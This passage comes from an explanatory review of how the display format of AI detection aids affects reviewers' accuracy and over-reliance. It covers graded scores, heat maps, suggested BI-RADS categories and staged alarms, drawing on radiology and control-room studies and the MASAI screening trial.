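The score adds two percentage points to the hit rate at the lenient criterion and eight at the strict one. Screening radiologists work at the strict end, so the extra information matters more to them than one would infer from the AUC. Researchers who compare formats by AUC should therefore expect a small difference even if their participants use the score perfectly.

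### Grey rings and turquoise rings

In the mid-2010s, psychologists compared the two formats in three laboratory experiments in which volunteers without medical expertise used a simulated aid. Each screen showed six patches of coloured dots, at most one of which was a target. The dots in a target patch tended towards red and those in the other patches towards blue-green, with enough overlap that even a perfect observer would have had a d′ of 2.5. The volunteers clicked on the patch that looked most like a target and rated it on a six-point scale. The experimenters calculated the AUC from these ratings.

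For every patch, the aid displayed a second signal that the computer drew independently of the dots, not an analysis of the colours. This signal was as informative as the dots, so a volunteer with the aid had more information than either source provided alone. The binary version put a grey ring around 90% of the targets and 10% of the other patches. The graded version, which the experimenters called "analog", put a ring around every patch, with a colour that ranged from grey for a weak signal to turquoise for a strong one.

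The experimenters also simulated an observer who adds the two signals and says yes if the largest of the six sums exceeds a criterion. To imitate the binary aid, they replaced every signal below the threshold with zero and every signal above it with the average strength. In 10,000 trials per setting, the graded aid did better than the binary one at all three signal strengths they reported, as expected from the likelihood ratios. The prediction applies to people only if they combine the aid's evidence with their own in roughly this way.

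| Experiment | Volunteers | Trials with a target | Discrimination (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15, one excluded | 50% | Graded better than binary (p = 0.017) |
| 2 | 12 | 50% or 10% | Graded better than a liberal flag (p < 0.03), not clearly better than a more conservative one (p = 0.10) |
| 3 | 15 | 50% | Graded better than binary (p = 0.02); grading only the flagged patches also better than binary (p = 0.036) |

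The advantage appeared in all three experiments, but it was small. In the first, the graded rings also cost no extra time.

The second experiment tested whether the binary aid had simply had the wrong threshold. A liberal flag marked 95% of the targets and 20% of the other patches, and a conservative flag marked 80% and 5%. Discrimination was about the same with both, so changing the threshold did not provide the benefit of a graded display. The flags differed greatly in how often they were right. If the percentages apply to each of the six patches, as the description implies, about 7% of the liberal flag's rings were correct at low prevalence, compared with 59% of the conservative flag's at high prevalence. The experimenters concluded that the volunteers did not use the two flags differently. The evidence for this is weak, because there were 12 people and 40 target trials for each combination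 of aid and prevalence, and because a change in the volunteers' criterion would not affect the AUC.

The graded rings did not stop the volunteers from missing more targets when targets were rare.

The third experiment is the most useful for a designer. The experimenters replaced the rings with asterisks and added a version that used graded colours only for the patches a binary aid would have flagged, leaving the others white. This version beat the plain flag and was about one percentage point of AUC behind the full display, a difference that could be due to chance. A product that already draws boxes could therefore get much of the benefit by colouring them according to their scores. The older CAD system that Gilbert and colleagues studied similarly drew larger prompts for stronger evidence.

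Other laboratory work gives reason for doubt. People who use decision aids often fall short of the statistical ideal, and in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley compared people's results with seven models of how a person might combine their own judgement with an aid's. In *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), they tested whether a better format would help. Participants decided whether an image of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange, with advice from an aid that was right 93% of the time. The aid gave a binary judgement and showed its strength as a raw value, a likelihood ratio or a confidence rating. A later experiment used words, with or without a graphic. Performance was similar in every format and matched some of the least efficient models.

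These results conflict less than they seem to, because Bartlett and McCarley compared formats that all showed the strength of the evidence in some way, whereas the ring experiments compared showing it with not showing it. But the results do undermine the simulation's assumption that people add up the evidence. Someone who follows the aid on some trials and ignores it on others gains little from knowing exactly how strong its signal is. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, confidence information also did not help people managing uncrewed vehicles.

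### A higher AUC does not mean less over-reliance

The ring experiments measured how well people told targets from non-targets, which does not by itself show that they followed wrong advice less often. If the example radiologist stopped looking at the images and copied the aid's score every time, her AUC would rise from 0.92 to 0.96, but she would also repeat all of the aid's errors. Copying a binary flag would not work nearly as well, because a flag gives only two levels of evidence. A graded display can therefore raise the AUC by making the aid easier to copy.

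To find out whether this happens, a researcher has to compare cases where the aid was wrong with cases where it was right. The reported results of the ring experiments do not include that comparison.

Of the example aid's 993 false flags at 1% prevalence, 768 score between 1.28 and 2. Showing the radiologist these scores should reduce commission errors, because she can see that the evidence is weak. Thirteen false flags score above 3, and for these a display that emphasises how strong the evidence is may make her more likely to follow the aid. She would probably make fewer commission errors in total, but those that remained would be harder to catch.

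Omission errors depend on what the display shows below the threshold. A heat map that faintly coloured everything scoring above 0.5 would cover nine of the 11 targets that the aid misses, but also about 2,060 non-targets. A radiologist could not investigate all of these cases, although she would see that they are less clearly normal than the uncoloured ones. Grading only the flagged cases avoids this clutter but gives her no new reason to search the unflagged ones.

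### One AI program, several displays

Two teams have varied how a commercial deep-learning program for chest X-rays displays its results, without changing the program itself. In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (2023), Hong, Hwang and colleagues had five trainee radiologists in Seoul read X-rays from 249 emergency patients, 162 of whom had a significant abnormality. Each trainee read every X-ray once with each of three displays, in random order and at least a month apart.

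The first display outlined each suspected abnormality and printed the program's confidence beside it as a percentage. The second used a heat map, with red for high confidence and blue for low. The third combined the two. All three showed only findings with a confidence of at least 15%.

| | Hit rate | Share of individual abnormalities found |
|---|---|---|
| Outline and number | 68.2% | 63.9% |
| Heat map | 70.3% | 66.8% |
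| Both | 71.5% | 67.5% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 81.4% |

Specificity was between 89.0% and 89.4% with every display, so the extra hits did not come from a greater willingness to call X-rays abnormal. The gain was small, however. The combined display helped the average trainee identify about five more of the 162 abnormal X-rays than the outline did (p = 0.007). The heat map's hit rate was not reliably different from the outline's (p = 0.129).

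All three displays were graded, since even the outline came with a number, so this result compares a printed number with a colour and doesn't show that graded scores work better than binary flags. The heat map may have helped because a patch of red is hard to overlook, whatever it indicates about the strength of the evidence. Hong and colleagues make a similar point about attention, but also warn that readers may neglect a pale blue finding that they would have checked if it had the same outline as the others.

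The program found far more abnormalities than the trainees who used it. Hong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the trainees rejected many of its correct findings. But part of the gap is because the program called X-rays abnormal more readily. It raised false alarms on about 30% of the normal X-rays (specificity 70.1%), compared with 11% for the trainees. The study cannot show which display led to more over-reliance, because nobody read the X-rays without the AI and the results do not separate the trainees' responses to correct advice from their responses to wrong advice.

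Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces*, did include readings without AI. Eight fully trained radiologists and two trainees in Melbourne looked for lung nodules and masses, which are rounded spots that may be cancer, on 140 X-rays. Eighty-one of the X-rays showed a confirmed nodule and 59 were normal. The results go against the idea that showing more is better:

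| Display | AUC | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | |
| Text only | 0.87 | p < 0.001 |
| Text and confidence score | 0.77 | p = 0.46 |
| Text, confidence score and image overlay | 0.80 | p = 0.66 |

The text-only version is the closest to a binary flag, because it has no score and no marking on the image. It was the only display that gave clearly better results than working without AI.

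These figures do not establish that the confidence score did harm. The gain with text and the drop with text and a score are both five percentage points, but the p-value is tiny for the gain and large for the drop. The estimate of the drop must therefore be much less certain, perhaps because the score affected some radiologists very differently from others. Tang and colleagues also tested each display against no AI, and one display can differ significantly from no AI when another does not, without the two differing significantly from each other.

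Still, adding a score and an overlay produced no visible benefit, possibly because of the test conditions. Tang and colleagues gave the radiologists 25 seconds per case. Reading a text, interpreting a score and comparing an overlay with the X-ray left less of that time for examining the X-ray itself. The score and the overlay also appeared only when the program predicted an abnormality, so they could not show a radiologist how close a negative result had been to a positive one. Hong's trainees had a month between sessions, and the described procedure mentions no such time limit, which may be one reason the fullest display did better there. The two studies also used different programs and looked for different things.

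### Why preference is a poor guide

Eight of the ten radiologists in Melbourne preferred the version with text, score and overlay, but their average AUC was 0.80 with it and 0.87 with the text alone, so a hospital that let them choose would probably have bought the worse of the two. In Seoul, three of the five trainees liked the combined display best, and it also had the highest hit rate. They also rated it the most tiring to look at, which might matter more over a full working day than in an experiment. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants rated predicted probabilities most favourably but were not reliably more accurate with them than with heat maps, explanations or the prediction alone.

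This is probably because reviewers can judge how clear a display is but not how it affects their decisions. In a reader study, they usually get no feedback on individual cases. In screening, a radiologist may learn only years later that she missed a cancer, if she learns at all, and will not remember what the screen looked like. A detailed display also gives her something to check the advice against, which can reassure her even when it does not help her recognise an error.

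It is still useful to ask radiologists what they prefer, because they notice practical problems that an AUC doesn't measure. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they warned against crowded screens and wanted to be able to switch the heat map off.

### Do people follow a wrong score less often?

Two recent studies did separate right advice from wrong advice, although neither included a plain flag for comparison. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) recruited 54 students and 40 radiographers, who take X-rays and in some countries also report on them. Each participant viewed three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21, and decided whether each showed an abnormality. They then saw a heat map from a deep-learning program and decided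 again, and finally saw the program's yes-or-no diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The program was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

| Accuracy of all participants | Before advice | After the heat map | After the diagnosis and percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49% | 49% | 63% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 59% | 58% |

Showing the diagnosis with its percentage improved accuracy substantially when the diagnosis was right and reduced it somewhat when it was wrong. The reduction was larger among students, whose accuracy fell from 59% to 49%, than among radiographers, whose accuracy fell from 69% to 64%, but these declines were not statistically significant. In examinations with an abnormality, however, the heat map alone significantly reduced accuracy, from about 66% to 58%, before the diagnosis raised it to 72%.

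Part of the trouble with this heat map is that it was a saliency map rather than a graded score. A saliency map highlights the parts of the image that most influenced the program's output. When the program classifies an image as normal, a bright area may mark the part that most supported that result. A reviewer who takes brightness as a sign of disease will draw the opposite conclusion. A saliency map can look like a heat map of graded scores, so anyone choosing a product should find out which kind it displays.

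The comparison between the heat map and the diagnosis is also weak because participants always saw the heat map first, and they judged it one image at a time but the diagnosis for the whole examination. More than 40% of them took part on a mobile phone. The confidence percentages were unreliable too. In one examination with an abnormality, the program gave the wrong diagnosis with 99.3% confidence.

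In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues showed more extreme errors to 20 radiology residents in Ankara. They wrote 15 fictional breast cases with the help of ChatGPT. The residents read a description of each case, without seeing images, together with an estimated percentage risk of cancer and a short interpretation of it. In about half the cases, the estimate was deliberately wrong by between 33 and 80 percentage points. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of the cases with a suitable estimate and 45.3% of those with a wrong one. Advanced residents, who had completed a rotation in breast radiology, did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

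The early-stage residents rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of 3 out of 5, compared with 4 for the suitable ones. They had some doubts about the wrong estimates but were still misled by them. Showing beginners a number evidently does not protect them if the number is badly wrong. The 32-point drop may overstate the harm, though, because the suitable estimates may have raised the residents' accuracy above its normal level, and there were no cases without AI for comparison. The drop also cannot show whether a wrong flag would have misled them more or less than a wrong percentage did.

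### Calibration: what a score of 80 means

People naturally read a score of 80 as an 80% chance. That reading is correct if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the cases that receive an 80 really are positive. Calibration is different from discrimination, which is how well the scores rank positive cases above negative ones. A program that gave every cancer a score of 52 and every healthy woman a score of 51 would have a perfect AUC, but its scores would be useless as probabilities.

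Many programs do not produce probabilities. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* describes how a program from the same product line as the one in Seoul scores a chest X-ray. The program makes a rough map of how likely an abnormality is at each location, then uses the highest value on the map as a score from 0 to 100 for the whole image. This procedure does not guarantee that 80% of the X-rays with a score of 80 are abnormal, and Hong and colleagues caution that the program's confidence does not properly reflect the probability of an abnormality.

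In *Automated identification of chest radiographs with referable abnormality with deep learning*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) checked a commercial program on 1,135 consecutive emergency patients. The program's scores overestimated the chance of an abnormality, so the researchers corrected them with a simple recalibration based on how often cases with such scores turned out to be abnormal. Discrimination stayed the same, as it must when a correction preserves the order of the cases. This is an inexpensive improvement for a hospital because it does not require a new algorithm. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics* suggests showing clinicians the original output next to the calibrated value.

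Calibration does not transfer between populations. In the first table of this section, the example aid's score of 3 means a 99% chance of a target at 50% prevalence and a 45% chance at 1%. If the manufacturer calibrated the display on a test set in which half the cases were cancers, a radiologist in screening would see "99%" beside patches that are harmless more often than not. This could be worse than a flag, because an experienced radiologist has learned that most flags are false but has less reason to doubt an explicit 99%.

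A confidence score can also fail to show how strong the evidence is. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, researchers asked three general-purpose AI models from 2024 to look for wrist fractures in children and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 90 for 99.4% of the images. None of the three models' confidence scores contained diagnostic information beyond the yes-or-no answer. Newer models may do better, but it is easy to test, before installing a display, whether correct and incorrect answers receive the same average confidence. If they do, the score doesn't help reviewers judge which answers are more likely to be correct.

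Even a reliable score is hard to interpret on its own. In *Is a score enough?* (2025), Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues point out that one mammography program scores from 1 to 10 while another uses percentages, and that a software update can change what a given score means. Two radiologists may also disagree about which score justifies a biopsy. Colours can be hard to read too, since about 8% of men of European descent have difficulty telling red from green.

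Bernstein and colleagues propose printing two error rates, calculated from the hospital's own past cases, beside each score. The false discovery rate is the share of patients with that score or higher who are healthy. The false omission rate is the share of patients with a lower score who have the disease. In their example, a score of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 has a false discovery rate of 98% and a false omission rate of 0.24%. In *A universal translator for AI scores* (2025), Chung, Bernstein and colleagues estimated such rates for an open-source breast cancer program. It is still a hypothesis that showing these rates improves radiologists' decisions, and Bernstein and colleagues describe an experiment that could test it.

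The proposal would give radiologists a realistic sense of how often the program is wrong, but it brings back some of the averaging that makes a flag uninformative. On the example aid, the false discovery rate for a score of 1.3 covers every case that scores 1.3 or higher. At 1% prevalence, that rate is about 92%, which suggests the patient has about an 8% chance of having the disease. Among cases that score exactly 1.3, the chance is 1.1%. The rate therefore makes disease seem more likely than it is for the lowest-scoring cases it covers, which are also the most numerous.

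A hospital could avoid this by reporting how often past cases with similar scores turned out to be positive, but it would need enough positive cases at every level of the scale. About 50 of every 10,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, so ten score bands would contain an average of about five cancers each, far too few for a reliable percentage. Wider bands give more reliable percentages, but a display with only a few of them is close to a set of ordered categories.

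## Ordered categories: suggested ratings and staged alarms

A designer creates ordered categories by dividing a score at several cutoffs. One cutoff gives the two levels of a binary flag, and three give four levels. The benefit of the categories depends on how much of the score's information they keep and on whether reviewers respond differently to each level.

### Four levels from one score

The example aid's scores average 0 for non-targets and 2.5 for targets. Cutoffs at 0.5, 1.28 and 2.0 divide the scores into four levels. A level's likelihood ratio is the share of targets that fall into it divided by the share of non-targets that do. Level 3, from 1.28 to 2.0, contains 19.7% of targets and 7.8% of non-targets, so its ratio is about 2.5. At 10% prevalence, the odds of a target start at 1 to 9. A level 3 rating raises them to about 2.5 to 9, or a 22% chance.

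| Level | Score | Share of targets | Share of non-targets | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a target at 10% prevalence | At 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.5 | 2.3% | 69.1% | 0.03 | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 0.5 to 1.28 | 8.8% | 20.8% | 0.42 | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1.28 to 2.0 | 19.7% | 7.8% | 2.5 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 4 | Above 2.0 | 69.1% | 2.3% | 30 | 77% | 23% |

A flag with its threshold at 1.28 puts the same box on levels 3 and 4 and nothing on levels 1 and 2. At 10% prevalence, a case with a box has a 50% chance of containing a target, and a case without one has about a 1% chance. With four levels, the radiologist can tell level 4 cases, which have a 77% chance, from level 3 cases, which have a 22% chance. Level 2 makes up only a quarter of the cases without a box but contains about 80% of their targets, so she also knows which of those cases are most likely to be worth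 a second look.

Advice with four levels keeps most of the information that the flag discards. Suppose the radiologist with a d′ of 2 combines the aid's output perfectly with her own independent evidence and raises false alarms on 2% of non-targets. She finds about 85% of targets with four levels, 79% with the flag and 87% with the full score.

Categories exaggerate small differences between cases near a cutoff. At 10% prevalence, a case that scores 1.9 has a 36% chance of containing a target and a case that scores 2.1 has a 48% chance, but their levels imply 22% and 77%. A slightly different image of the same breast could move a patient from one level to the other. A flag has the same problem at its single cutoff. For cases that score 1.2 and 1.3, which are almost identical, the flag implies chances of about 1% and 50%, while the four levels imply 4.5% and 22%. Adding levels therefore makes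 the jump at the flag's cutoff smaller but creates jumps at new cutoffs.

### When the suggested BI-RADS category is wrong

The most striking radiology results on suggested categories come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to give BI-RADS ratings to 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the researchers presented as an AI system's output. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

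| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers rated two or three correctly on average, and very experienced readers rated five or six correctly. Experience helped most when the suggested category was too high, an error that could lead to needless tests or biopsies in a clinic.

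These drops are much larger than those in most studies of flags and scores. This may be because the suggestion was on the same scale as the radiologist's answer, so she could enter it unchanged. Given a score of 62 out of 100, she would have had to choose the category herself.

Copying could explain the gap between the two columns. If each reader copied the suggestion on a fixed share of the mammograms and rated the rest independently, her copied ratings would be right only when the suggestion was right. The gap would then equal the share she copied, which comes to 60% for inexperienced readers, 57% for moderately experienced ones and 37% for very experienced ones. On the mammograms they rated independently, the three groups would have been right 49%, 57% and 72% of the time.

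Those numbers are plausible, but they are not proof that anyone copied the suggestions. The calculation is valid only if the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the others and readers copied wrong suggestions as often as right ones. Readers could also produce a large gap by moving their own ratings part of the way towards the suggestions. Since every mammogram came with a suggestion, the gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

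Other features of the experiment may have mattered as much as the scale. Ten correct suggestions in a row gave readers a good reason to trust the next one. The category was also not the only advice on the screen, because the interface had a heat map that readers could turn off, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, a news article from the Radiological Society of North America. Readers may also have examined the images less carefully, which could cause errors with any format. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers in the British eye-tracking study looked at cancers less often and for less time when the AI had missed them.

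Copying therefore remains a hypothesis. To test it, a researcher could give two groups the same mammograms with the same errors in the aid's ratings, show one group "BI-RADS 4" and the other "level 3 of 4", and count how often each group's wrong ratings match the aid's. Dratsch's experiment used only one format. The pilot study *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* used a suitable measure, the distance of each rating from both the true category and the AI's suggestion, but it varied the explanations and how researchers shaped radiologists' attitudes to the AI beforehand, so it addressed a different question.

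### Suspicion levels and changes of mind

A four-level display can use a different scale from the reviewer's. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents in Romania rated 223 breasts twice, first without AI and then with it at least four weeks later. The commercial program marked suspicious areas and classified each breast as having no findings or low, medium or high suspicion. At the second session, the residents also saw their earlier ratings and could keep or change them.

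| AI output | Readings | Residents raised the rating | Residents lowered the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No findings | 1,460 | 12 (1%) | 67 (5%) |
| Low suspicion | 70 | 1 (1%) | 5 (7%) |
| Medium suspicion | 370 | 49 (13%) | 16 (4%) |
| High suspicion | 330 | 63 (19%) | 3 (1%) |

The residents evidently distinguished medium from high suspicion. They seem to have treated low suspicion much like no findings, since they lowered five ratings and raised only one. But this is very thin evidence, because the program gave that level to only seven breasts. (The low-suspicion counts come from subtracting the other rows from the totals.)

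Overall, the residents changed 9.7% of their ratings, far less than the 60% copying rate calculated for Dratsch's inexperienced readers. The less familiar scale may not be the reason, because Cîrlig's residents could see their earlier ratings and nobody had planted errors in the AI's output. The program may also have agreed with them in many cases.

The residents' decisions on the most suspicious breasts improved. For BI-RADS 4 or above, their hit rate rose from 72.0% to 82.3% while specificity stayed at about 93.8%. From these figures, d′ rises from about 2.1 to 2.5, so the residents did more than lower their criterion. The standard was the consensus of two experts, however, and not a biopsy result. Since no group repeated the readings without AI, some of the gain may also come from seeing the images again. Exact agreement with the experts' category hardly changed, from 46.6% to 47.6%. (The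 unaided figure is close to the 49% that the copying calculation gives for Dratsch's inexperienced readers, although the two studies used different cases.)

The AI output was more strongly associated with changes in confidence than with changes in rating. The residents became more confident in 372 readings and less confident in 57. They changed only their confidence in 325 readings, and in 83% of these they said they did so because they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. They gave that reason for only 32% of the changed ratings, and for 37% they said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked.

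A study that counts only correct and incorrect ratings would miss this reassurance. Suppose a resident has given a cancer a low rating but feels unsure. If the program displays "no findings", her rating may stay the same, so her measured accuracy does not fall, but she may be less inclined to ask a colleague. The AI also has the most influence when residents are unsure. In Cîrlig's study, residents changed 27.0% of the ratings they had made with a confidence of 2 out of 5, compared with 3.6% of those they had made with a confidence of 5.

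### A risk estimate with an interpretation

Dratsch suggested, according to RSNA, that showing the probability of each output could protect users against automation bias. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues showed the 20 residents in their simulation a probability with a written interpretation, so the residents in effect saw a category as well as a number. The categories were low risk (up to 32%), intermediate risk (33% to 66%) and high risk (67% and above). Every wrong estimate fell into the wrong category, so its written interpretation was also wrong.

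The wrong estimates affected early-stage residents' BI-RADS ratings as well as their choice of next step. These residents placed 57.3% of cases in the right BI-RADS group with a suitable estimate and 38.7% with a wrong one. Advanced residents placed 88.0% and 85.3% correctly. The most dangerous errors were in the malignant cases, where the wrong estimate was too low. In those cases, early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 23 of 25 readings with a suitable estimate, but in only 12 of 25 with a wrong one.

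Residents sometimes gave the right rating and then made the wrong decision. In 19.4% of the readings where they chose the right BI-RADS group despite a wrong estimate, they still followed the estimate when choosing the next step. The opposite, a wrong rating with the right next step, occurred in 4.3%. A hospital that tests a display should therefore record what reviewers would do for the patient as well as how they rate the image.

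This is not a fair test of Dratsch's suggestion, because the wrong estimates here were far from the truth, whereas a reviewer can take a well-calibrated probability close to 50% as a warning. A number is a useful safeguard only if it is roughly right or the reviewer knows enough to doubt it. The advanced residents did doubt the wrong estimates, with a median confidence of 1 out of 5, compared with 5 for the suitable ones. The beginners' confidence dropped much less.

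### Staged alarms in control rooms

Researchers who study cockpits and control rooms have worked on ordered categories for much longer. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed the likelihood alarm, which has several stages and uses colour or wording to indicate how likely a real problem is. *Enhancing Decision Making by Implementing Likelihood Alarm Technology in Integrated Displays* (Clark and Bustamante, 2008) reports that in the original study the alarm improved operators' performance on both their main task and their monitoring task, without overloading their attention.

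The case for staged alarms rests partly on a habit called probability matching. If people learn that 80% of an alarm's signals are correct, they tend to respond to about 80% of them. Someone who responds to every signal is right 80% of the time, but someone who responds to a random 80% and ignores the rest is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Stages give people a better basis for choosing which signals to ignore.

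To test this, Clark and Bustamante had 40 students in a flight simulator keep an aircraft level, manage its fuel and decide whether to acknowledge engine alarms. The students' decisions were more accurate with staged alarms than with binary ones (better discrimination, in signal detection terms), especially when the probability of a malfunction was 10% rather than 90%. The type of alarm had no effect on how ready they were to respond (the criterion).

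*Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, by Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012), found a larger effect, but the design of the alarms largely guaranteed it. Sixty students ran a simulated water system while responding to alarms for two kinds of fault. The binary alarm was right half the time, and because every alarm looked the same, students could only guess which were true. With the three-state version, "Alarm" was right 90% of the time and "Warning" 10%. For the first fault, the students' ability to tell true alarms from false ones was 0.92 with three states and 0.47 with two, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

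The students' diagnoses after they had access to the instruments are more informative. For the first fault, they scored 0.97 with three states and 0.92 with two. For the second, whose instruments could mislead, they scored 0.76 and 0.66. However, a low stage can lead people to skip a useful check. Students tended not to respond to warnings, so they did not check the instruments behind them. When the first fault had a three-state alarm and the second a binary one, these omissions made the second fault harder to recognise.

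### Two, three and four stages

*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) tested 44 students in a simulated chemical plant to find out how many stages are useful. The students worked out how much of various chemicals to order while an alarm system checked 100 containers, 30% of which were faulty. At each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container. They could not inspect it, so they had only the alarm to go on. They lost as many points for repairing a good container as for ignoring a faulty one.

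Each system raised 68 alerts and had a d′ of 1.7. The binary system's red alarms were right 43% of the time. The three-stage system divided the same alerts into 16 red alarms (88% right) and 52 yellow warnings (29% right). The four-stage system kept the same 16 red alarms but split the warnings into 18 amber (50% right) and 34 yellow (18% right).

With the binary alarm, the students repaired 38 of the 68 containers. With three stages, they responded to all 16 alarms and 12 of the 52 warnings. With four, they responded to all 16 alarms, 12 of the 18 amber warnings and one of the 34 yellow ones. Wiczorek and colleagues found that each additional stage led to significantly fewer wrong decisions. The improvement was mainly in false alarms, and the number of misses did not differ reliably. The stages had no effect on the ordering task.

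Multiplying the average responses by the share of correct alerts at each stage gives an estimate of the errors:

| System | False alarms | Misses | Wrong decisions | Wrong decisions with the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 22 | 13 | 35 | 29 |
| Three stages | 10 | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| Four stages | 9 | 9 | 18 | 17 |

The last column assumes that a student responds only to stages that are right more than half the time. The best strategy is to ignore every alert from the binary alarm and to respond only to red alarms in either staged system. An amber warning is as likely to be wrong as right, so responding to it makes no difference. A perfectly rational student would therefore gain nothing from the fourth stage, but real students did gain from it because they made fewer pointless repairs once the weakest alerts had their own colour.

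In an earlier experiment, Wiczorek and Manzey's *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, people responded to about 70% of binary alarms. With three stages, they responded to 99% of the alarms and 31% of the warnings, or 47% of all alerts. Stages can therefore make people ignore more alerts overall while ignoring fewer of the important ones, so response rates by stage are a better way to monitor a new display than the overall rate.

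### Merged stages and the strict binary alarm

With the four-stage system, the students responded to all red alarms and most amber ones, but almost never to yellow ones. They may have used it as a binary alarm with a higher threshold, which could explain the result. In that case, an ordinary binary alarm with that higher threshold might have done just as well.

Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey (2019), in *Do we really need more stages?*, tested this by comparing three-stage and four-stage alarms with a liberal and a conservative binary alarm. They measured joint sensitivity, or how well the person and the alarm together distinguish real problems from false ones. Only the four-stage alarm and the conservative binary alarm improved on the liberal one. People using the conservative alarm also missed fewer real problems than those using any other system, even though the alarm itself missed more.

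The figures from the chemical plant show how a higher threshold can reduce misses if it makes people comply much more often. The 68 alerts covered about 29 faulty containers. A strict binary alarm set at the boundary between yellow and amber would raise 34 alerts covering 23 of them, so about 68% of its alarms would be right, but it would not flag the other six. If people responded to every strict alarm, they would miss only those six, compared with about 13 under the liberal alarm. They would still miss fewer than 13 if they responded to more than about 71% of the strict alarms.

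This result favours a strict flag over several stages in some settings, but applying it to screening mammography would be risky. Nearly a third of the containers were faulty, so a stricter threshold could make most alarms correct. At a prevalence of 1%, the example aid's threshold would have to rise to about 2.6 to achieve that, and the aid would then miss more than half of the targets. A radiologist also looks at unmarked images, so the harm from a missed target depends on how well she searches them. The chemical plant task could not measure this because the students had no way to inspect the containers.

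In the chemical plant experiment, the three-stage system led to fewer wrong decisions than the liberal binary alarm, but in the later study it did not improve joint sensitivity. These results do not strictly contradict each other, because a better criterion can reduce wrong decisions even when discrimination does not improve. However, they suggest that the benefit of a single intermediate stage is less certain than the early work implied.

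### MASAI: using risk levels to route cases

A hospital can also use ordered levels to decide who looks at a case. In the AI arm of MASAI, the Swedish screening trial, the program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control arm, two radiologists read every examination. If about a tenth of examinations score 10, this rule reduces the readings for every ten women from 20 to 11, or by 45%, which is close to the 44% reduction in the trial.

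An aid with such a role can cause harm even if no reviewer looks at its advice, because a cancer that gets a low score is not checked by a second reader. The most important test is therefore the number of interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. In the trial's latest results, Sánchez reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), which met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported reading was not unacceptably worse. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer at stage T2 or higher (38 compared with 48).

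Finding the extra cancers at screening apparently did not lead to more recalls that turned out to be unnecessary. In an interim analysis of 80,033 women, 1.5% in each arm had a false-positive result. None of the analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused illness.

MASAI is good evidence for this way of organising screening, but it compared whole workflows, so it cannot show whether ten levels are better than four or than a flag. A trial to isolate the effect of format would use the same program and routing rule in both arms and vary only what the radiologists saw.

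### Choosing the number, names and cut points

Four levels are a reasonable starting point, since in the worked example the hit rate is only about two percentage points lower than with the full score. Each level should lead reviewers to do something different. If a department's records show that reviewers treat two neighbouring levels alike, the department can merge them. If reviewers treat all four as two, the department should consider a binary flag with the threshold they already use. Rare levels are also a problem, because reviewers see them too seldom to learn what they mean. In Cîrlig's study, the program used "low suspicion" for 3% of breasts.

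More levels also make it harder to check how often each one is right. Of the roughly 50 cancers among 10,000 screened women, the example aid would put about 35 in level 4, 10 in level 3, 4 in level 2 and 1 in level 1. One year of data from a hospital that screens that many women a year would give a usable estimate for level 4 but almost no information about level 1.

The names should describe the aid's evidence at the prevalence where the hospital will use it. "Probable cancer" would be a fair name for level 4 at 10% prevalence, where the chance of a target is 77%, but not at 1%, where it is 23%. Radiologists would learn more from "about 1 in 4" printed beside the level than from any adjective. The bottom level should not have a name such as "normal" or "OK", since it still contains about 2% of targets. For now, it may also be worth keeping the aid's names different from those on the reviewer's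 own scale. Reviewers would have to make a small effort to translate between the two, but this would prevent some errors if the copying hypothesis is right.

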